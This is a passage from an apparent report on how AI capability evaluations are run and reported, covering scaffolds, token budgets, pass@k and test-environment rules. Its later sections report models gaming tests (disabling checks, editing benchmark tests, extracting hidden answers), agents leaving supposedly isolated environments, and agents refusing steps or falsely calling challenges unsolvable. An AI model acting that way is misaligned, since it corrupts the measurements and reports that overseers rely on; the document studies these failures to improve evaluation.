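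The Provider Adapter harness is fairly light tailoring. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver, search algorithms and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Nvidia went further with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the benchmark. TNW reports that the model cleared every level in a scaffold that Nvidia built. A model that trails Astra by 32 points in the Standard harness can therefore look just as good with enough work on its scaffold.

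Public reporting of Astra's scores was uneven. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9% and said that the model had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize published both figures the same day, as did at least one trade press article, Buntz's (2026) *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% also spread widely, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the two results differed in scaffold as well as model. TNW printed this comparison and later corrected it.

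The comparable scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92. A comparable score for the 99.9% is harder to find. The nearest figure for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3%, but that comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones. Astra is far ahead on either basis, so the mistake exaggerated a real advance. If the two models had been close in ability, the same mistake could have reversed their ranking.

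Even the matching pair may not be fully comparable. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. If ARC Prize held Sol to the cap, the two models had different budgets.

People also omit labels when they draw further claims from a score. ARC Prize's summary states that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The post explains only further down that this was in the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, giving the same 96% without naming the harness.

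### How tailoring overfits

A tailored scaffold may score well because it brings out an ability the model has, or because its builder worked out how to do the tasks and put that knowledge into the scaffold. ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-crafted scaffold, and The Decoder reports that it scored 97.1% on a game known in advance and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into one scaffold on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That scaffold scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the official scores of frontier models were around 1% or lower.

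By contrast, retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any particular game. According to the vendor blog Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet makes the same distinction, accepting general settings available to every API user but not scaffolds made to solve the benchmark.

Evaluators can overfit without writing any answers into the scaffold. Suppose they try 20 versions of a prompt on 50 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. The measured scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If they vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. The evaluators would pick that version and report 63%, but it would score about 50% on new tasks. Trying more versions increases the inflation.

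The remedy is to keep separate tasks for the reported score. The International Network calls the failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends three sets that don't overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few tasks, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | Typically 70–80% of tasks | Choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the elicitation |
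| Final | Typically 20–30% of tasks | Producing the reported score once tuning is complete |

The percentages are a rule of thumb. The number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets matters more than their share of the benchmark, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark could tune on a much smaller part of it. For more detail on the split, the network refers readers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist that also covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study and preventing leaks between the sets.

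The split makes the final score less precise. With 200 tasks, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune on 150 and keep 46 for the final score. If the model gets one attempt at each of those 46 and solves half, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14 percentage points either way. That may be too wide to distinguish two good models, or to show that a model is safely below a threshold.

A final set also stops evaluators only from reporting too high a score; it doesn't show whether they elicited enough. METR (2024) tried to deal with both problems in an early protocol. It asked evaluators to fix the causes of failure on a development set, report on a separate test set and check for signs of overfitting. They also had to summarise what went wrong in each run they counted as a failure. A failure could stand if, for example, the evaluators had tried and failed to fix its cause on the development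 set, or if it had never appeared there. An auditor can learn much more from these summaries than from a statement that the team made "reasonable efforts".

Even a clean split protects only against overfitting to particular tasks. If all the tasks come from one benchmark, a scaffold can still overfit to what they have in common, such as how the benchmark's designers hide flaws in test servers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a score on a test set supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set.

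An attacker targeting one network can overfit a scaffold to it, because the scaffold doesn't need to work anywhere else. A test on unfamiliar tasks could therefore understate how much the model would help in a targeted attack. Evaluators could study such an attack separately, provided they record how much of it people worked out and how much came from the model.

### Would one standard stack settle the matter?

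Zhu and colleagues want every comparison between models to use the same "stack", meaning everything around the model, including the scaffold and the environment, so that any difference in scores comes from the model. One test they looked at uses a prompt of about 200 words that only sets the output format. A general-purpose scaffold called smolagents uses about 2,000 words, with worked examples and instructions for planning and replanning. If evaluators report scores from both prompts as the model's skill with tools, they attribute the effect of the prompt to the model.

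Zhu and colleagues propose fixing how the scaffold calls the model, stores its history and reads its tool requests. Environments would have a set version and return to the same state before each run. Benchmark authors would still choose the tasks, tools and subject matter. Zhu and colleagues suggest smolagents as the reference scaffold and want evaluators to report the number of steps and tokens and the time taken, along with correctness.

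They compare this with a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce real flight but lets engineers compare two wings. The analogy works for ranking models only if the scaffold suits them equally well, and a scaffold can suit one model much better than another. Smolagents itself is the basis of the general-purpose scaffold that halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard.

Zhu and colleagues would also accept custom scaffolds that use the same model interface, tool handling and memory format, and they expect scores to remain directly comparable. This seems optimistic, because smaller details, such as how the scaffold handles a cut-off response, can change results by several points.

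Another option is to run all models in a leading commercial scaffold such as Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues reject this because the scaffold's developer has optimised it for its own models, so a competitor's score would partly reflect how well its model copes with a system made for another. That is a good reason not to use one company's product as the common scaffold, but it doesn't count against running each model in its own developer's scaffold. The research firm SemiAnalysis did this where possible in its GDPx test of long professional tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first in Claude Code with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's Antigravity with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex with 9.6%. A company choosing between these products can use that ranking directly, but it is much weaker evidence about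 which model is the most capable.

A standard scaffold will also become outdated. UK AISI lists new agent frameworks and elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again after release, since outsiders may use them to bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. Zhu and colleagues would number each version of the standard and not compare scores across versions. This keeps comparisons fair, but each new version interrupts the record of progress over time unless someone reruns the older models, some of which may no longer be available.

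The most serious objection to a common scaffold, at least for dangerous capabilities, is that attackers won't use it. Zhu and colleagues accept that controlled tests are less realistic, but liken them to a written exam, since a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a counterexample, because Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the common scaffold and cleared every level in another. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats test results as lower bounds, since people may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. A regulator who relied only on the common scaffold would have a fair ranking of models but might badly underestimate what all of them can do.

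### Reporting both figures

Evaluators should publish both a score on a common scaffold and a score on each model's best scaffold, because the two measure different things. ARC Prize has adopted a version of this, with separate results and a label for each harness. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators would report one score on a common scaffold and one with the best elicitation they could manage, and grade both the same way.

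Regulators should use the tuned score to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the common-scaffold score to rank it against other models. If the threshold is 60% and a model scores 45% in the common scaffold and 66% after tuning, it has crossed the threshold, assuming the higher score comes from fresh tasks and involves no cheating. A gap this large is also a reason to check whether other models have a gap that nobody has measured.

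Evaluators should also record the elicitation behind the higher figure. The International Network asks them to document what they changed in each round of tuning, why they changed it, how the score changed and which settings they discarded. For comparisons between models, it would help to add the staff time and computing costs spent on each model, and whether the developer helped the evaluators.

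Equal tuning effort can still leave some models further below their best possible scores than others, since one model may need a week of work where another needs an hour. The scores after each round of tuning are therefore more useful than the total hours. If the score rose from 40% to 52% to 61% and the team then ran out of time, 61% is a poor estimate of the model's upper bound. If five different approaches in a row added nothing, the estimate is more credible, although the team could still have missed a better idea.

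*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that their elicitation was adequate, and to stop development if they can't. The paper concedes that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule could halt a lot of work at once. Requiring developers to state and defend the elicitation assumption, without requiring them to stop if they fail, is easier to adopt and would give an auditor a specific claim to check.

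Publishing two figures costs more, though for many evaluators the extra computing may be less of an obstacle than the skilled work of tuning. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $359,000 at retail prices, but the two headline runs made up only about $45,000 of that. An evaluator with little money could run every model on the common scaffold and tune scaffolds only for those that score near a threshold. A model poorly suited to the common scaffold could then score too low to qualify for tuning, so the evaluator should also tune scaffolds for a few of the low scorers.

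People who repeat either figure also need to state the conditions under which it was measured. ARC Prize labelled its results clearly, but the mismatched comparison still spread. A developer can reduce this risk by naming the scaffold next to the number wherever it appears, including in the opening paragraph of a launch post, and by comparing its model only with scores from the same column.

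## How do token budgets and repeated attempts change the result?

A model usually solves more tasks when it can use more tokens, reason longer before each step, run for more hours or try again after a failure. A published score therefore applies only to the budget used, and readers need to know that budget to interpret the score. If model A scores 40% with 2 million tokens per task and model B scores 40% with 50 million, A is probably more capable.

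### Why larger budgets raise scores

With a small budget, an attempt may end before the model reaches the hard part. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of engineering tasks, limited each run to 115,000 output tokens. The model Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs. It used up its budget, presumably on reasoning, before writing any of the required work.

A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 289 software and cyber tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take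 an expert about 20 hours.

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it acts, can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness are an example.

### UK AISI's study of cyber tasks

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI in March 2026, reports a study with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Software summarised the history when it grew too long for the model to read. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

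AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase, about 5 points per doubling, could take the model across a risk threshold.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 tasks that required it to find a hidden string. None of the ten curves had flattened at the cap of 50 million tokens. The team measured this by the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

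slope = (success rate at the cap − success rate at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if its result is below 1. This is a low bar for "still rising" because each model made 355 attempts, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to clear it. The finding shows that 50 million tokens was not the limit for any of the models, but some may have had little left to gain.

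AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version's performance levelled off before that limit, after it had completed most of the attack.

The budget also affects a model's time horizon, which in AISI's work is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimates about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is probably much less certain. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI had warned in May that without the smaller cap, success rates would be too high to calculate horizons reliably. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster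 at the larger budget.

Other kinds of task respond less consistently. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models with budgets above the ones evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 mathematics problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
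| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the comparison starts at the top of the usual range of token budgets. Some published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow the equivalent of only 473,000 tokens. AISI found that performance on these two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

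On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, the cyber results may not apply to biology tests made up of written questions.

### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts. The probability that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the model solves the task at least once with a probability of about 67%. For a whole benchmark,

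pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

where *p* is the model's success rate on a task. The averaging has to come last. If a model solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 20%, but its pass@5 is 46%.

The choice of *k*, the number of attempts allowed per task, can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B solves every task 20% of the time. A leads 50% to 20% on single attempts, but B leads 67% to 50% on pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how further training affects performance over repeated attempts, recommends reporting results for several values of *k* for this reason.

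In practice, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from *n* attempts per task, of which *c* succeed. The standard estimate is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the earlier formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate needs at least *k* attempts per task. An evaluator who runs each task five times therefore can't give an unbiased pass@10.

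Rare successes are easy to miss when an evaluation allows only a few attempts. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of failing five times in a row, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Attempts aren't independent if a faulty tool breaks all of them, or if the first failed login locks the account or alerts the defenders. In those cases, five attempts may be little more likely to produce a success than one. A model that keeps notes on its failures may do better than the formula predicts.

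Evaluators also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Its results suggest starting with one long session and switching to fresh ones once the gains from continuing have slowed enough.

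### When an attacker can tell which attempt worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even if nobody could pick out the correct one. A hacker can usually identify it, for example by trying a stolen password. Someone with 20 plans for a biology experiment might have to try each one in a laboratory. Pass@k is therefore a realistic measure of many cyber capabilities but can greatly overstate how useful a model is for work that is hard to check.

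*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out, using problems with known answers. With enough attempts, models produced a correct answer to more than 95% of the problems. Methods for choosing among the answers, such as a majority vote or a second model that scores them, stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that an imperfect checker limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 15% of the accepted answers are correct. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept an answer, but they don't raise that 15%. Checking the same answer repeatedly helps less than expected, because a checker that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again.

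Evaluators can remove this difficulty by telling the model whether its answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Even the lower figure counts an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. AISI's cyber tests also gave feedback, which is reasonable because an attacker would normally see whether an exploit had worked.

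### GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check them, so there was no doubt about which attempts succeeded. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other models solved none.

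Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

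Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the benchmark run and three more in other runs. Every success on those three cost more than $300, so repeating the benchmark run might never have solved them. The combined five out of 68 isn't a pass@k score, because the budgets, setups and numbers of attempts varied. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the official score at 3% and lists the extra solutions separately.

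The extra solutions were also expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per conjecture solved.

By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 3% figure is a fair basis for comparing the five models at $300 per attempt, but it would have been a poor guide to what AI could soon solve with other models and budgets.

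### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

To compare models fairly, evaluators might give each of them the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or the same time. Each choice can favour a different model. In this invented example, all three models can solve the task:

| Model | Tokens needed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap but wordy | 12 million | $12 | 6 hours |
| B, concise but expensive | 4 million | $32 | 5 hours |
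| C, fast | 9 million | $27 | 2 hours |

Only B succeeds within a limit of 5 million tokens, only A within $20, and only C within 3 hours.

Token limits don't depend on prices or hardware speed, but the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of work. A total-token limit counts the history again each time the scaffold resends it, so it penalises models that work in many small steps. In one run in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, the agent made 153 requests of up to 164,000 tokens, but a typical request contained only about 2,900 new tokens. Limits on turns are even harder to compare. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 50 to 250 turns allows about 34 times as many tokens.

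Money is a better basis for judging what an attacker could afford, but prices change. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested Astra, OpenAI hadn't published its price, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that had stopped at a nominal $300 had cost $545 to $572. After recalculating the costs, they removed one solution, which had cost $405, and the run's score fell from three to two.

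Elapsed time matters most when defenders have a chance to respond, though it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half its runs, but GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half, a difference that their success rates without the limit don't show.

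Higher spending doesn't always go with better results. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on a set of hacking tasks rose with the budget. But on a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some of the other models.

### What evaluators should disclose

Evaluators should report every limit on tokens, turns, time, money and submissions, and whether the token limit includes input. They should also report the number of attempts per task, how they combined those attempts, and any feedback the model received. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task.

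Evaluators should also publish the tokens, money and time that the model used, separately for successes and failures, and give the date of the prices. Readers can then roughly convert between tokens, money and time.

The share of failures that hit a limit helps show whether the budget was too small. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, compared with 2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the rest ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A high share is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a larger budget would help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint international exercise, reports that one model reached the token limit in about 81% of its failures on a set of cyber tasks, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

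The most informative disclosure is a curve of the score against the token budget. Evaluators can produce the whole curve from one set of attempts with a high limit, by recording when each attempt succeeds and counting how many would have succeeded under lower limits. At AISI, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,600 per model.

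A curve made this way may understate results at small budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model that can see its remaining budget may pace itself. Such a model might work faster if it knew it had only 5 million tokens. A few runs with a real limit of 5 million would show how much this matters.

If a full curve is too much work, evaluators can report the score at the token limit and at half that limit. A model that scores 54% with 25 million tokens and 55% with 50 million has probably gained most of what a larger budget can offer in that configuration. If it scores 40% with 25 million and 55% with 50 million, a regulator should treat the 55% as a lower bound and ask for a longer test.

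## Which facts about the test environment and its rules must be reported?

Two evaluators can give the same model the same scaffold and token budget and still run different tests, because one may allow internet access that the other blocks, or accept a solution that the other rejects as cheating. In 2025, CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that it learned of the difference by reading transcripts other evaluators had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred configuration.

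### Tools, internet access and hardware

A tool may not work even if the scaffold offers it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failures. A tool may also stop working partway through a test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that some agents could not complete their tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, because of limits on how often they could use the sites.

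Broad permissions can raise an agent's score without any gain in ability. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, let agents change files anywhere in the test environment, including the benchmark's own tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks.

Internet access also tends to raise scores, sometimes because models can find the answers online. CAISI's *Background* reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. But models also use the internet to install software and read documentation, as a real attacker would, so blocking it completely may understate what they can do. CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to let models in cyber tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

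Hardware can affect an agent's score because the agent runs programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that hardware settings can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores were 6 points higher with the most resources than with the fewest (*p* < 0.01). According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic had treated the resources listed for each task as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit. Under a hard limit, a program that briefly needs more memory may crash even if the agent's approach is sound.

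To keep limits on time, memory and processing power from distorting scores, Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran its tasks with plenty of each to spare, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Evaluators who can't do this can at least report how many attempts ran out of time or memory.

### The provider and the safeguards

The same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it, because a provider may serve a compressed copy or add its own instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what input the agent received. Some of these instructions may also conflict.

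Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others, describes a run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in which models scored unexpectedly low. In the transcripts, agents refused key steps as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. Some refusals were harder to spot because the agent claimed the challenge was unsolvable.

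Evaluators should count refusals separately from other failures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 30, refuses 20 and fails 50 for other reasons. Its success rate is 30%, but it could have been anywhere from 30% to 50% if the model had tried every task. Testing a version of the model with fewer safeguards can narrow that range. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a version that OpenAI called "railfree".

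A report on dangerous capabilities needs to state which version of the model produced each score, including whether its safeguards were on. A low score with safeguards on may show that the safeguards work, but it gives little assurance about what someone could do after bypassing them.

### Targets and defenders

A live target can change between tests. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, many of which rely on real websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of these tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. A simulated target stays the same, so evaluators can repeat the test later, but it may lack obstacles that a live one has.

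Some tests also simulate people, such as τ-bench Airline, in which an agent must follow an airline's policy while handling a simulated customer's requests. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved tasks about equally reliably, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy when a customer pressured it. A benchmark with more compliant customers would have hidden this difference.

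In a cyber test, defenders affect which attacks can work. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular flaw but instead flooded it with random data. A defender might have noticed and blocked the traffic. Success on an undefended network therefore shows that a model can find a way in, but not that it could do so unnoticed. Reports should specify whether defenders could block an attack or only record it, since a test with passive monitoring may be almost as easy as one with no monitoring.

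| Feature | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Tool versions, what the agent could read or change, and any faults during the test |
| Internet access | None, approved sites only or unrestricted, and how the evaluators enforced the limit |
| Hardware and time | Processors, memory and time limits, and how many attempts exceeded them |
| Provider | Who ran the model, when, and any instructions the provider added |
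| Safeguards | Which were active, and how many attempts ended in a refusal |
| Target | Simulated or live, with a version or date |
| Defenders | Whether people or software watched for attacks, what they could do, and whether detection ended the attempt |

A report can describe the test environment and its rules briefly. Dubois and colleagues use a five-row table for their Cybench run. In it, they list the number of runs, the token limit, the tools and the operating system, and note that agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but had not been told explicitly that this was an evaluation.

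In 2026, agents left test environments that their evaluators believed were isolated, so reports should also state how the evaluators checked that the environment was isolated.

### What CAISI found when it looked for cheating

In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through its old transcripts for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI doesn't try to judge whether the model knew it was doing something wrong, because its concern is whether the score still measures the intended ability.

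CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using other language models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewer received a transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. The reviewer rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI averaged the ratings of several reviewers and kept cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded.

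| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

On Cybench, CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up later code in two of the 498 tasks, o4-mini passed five by disabling checks or fitting its code to the tests, and the other three models had no successful cases. Cheating therefore added about 1 percentage point to o4-mini's score, which could decide a close ranking.

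These shares may be too low, because the reviewers could have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but no guess was right. Newer models may succeed more often. CAISI cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

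CAISI's own instructions were partly to blame. CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up additional information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. A model that followed this rule strictly could score lower than one that ignored it. In its new instructions, CAISI allows models to download the source code, forbids them to look up published attacks and warns them that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

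CAISI wants benchmark developers to publish one set of rules that covers both what agents may use and what evaluators should tell them. Evaluators would then state only the rules they intend to enforce and mark violations as failures. Shared rules would make scores easier to compare, but a developer may have good reasons to depart from them, such as to test what a model can do with full internet access. The developer should then print the rules the model received in the report and explain the change.

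### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into a much larger cheating problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon at a success rate of 50%, rather than the 80% that AISI uses. Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under different rules for counting such attempts:

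| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which two succeed without cheating, four succeed by cheating and four fail. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if those attempts are left out. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so a change in the success rate on long tasks can change the time horizon substantially.

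Each rule for scoring cheating can distort the result. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly but taken an easier route. If it counts as success, the result partly measures how easy the test was to exploit. Leaving the attempts out assumes that they resemble the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on the hardest tasks. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

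METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. The confidence interval for the usual rule is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about whether that rule is the right one.

The rule for scoring cheating also affects how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus.

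METR still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and development, and that its abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator who saw only the 11.3-hour figure might wrongly assume that METR based its conclusion on it.

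When cheating is common, evaluators should publish the score under each rule, the number of cheating attempts, and how many succeeded. They should also publish the prompts, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats. In evaluations of cyber capabilities, they should describe successful exploits separately, because these may demonstrate some of the skills the evaluators wanted to measure.

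### Broken tasks and unreliable graders

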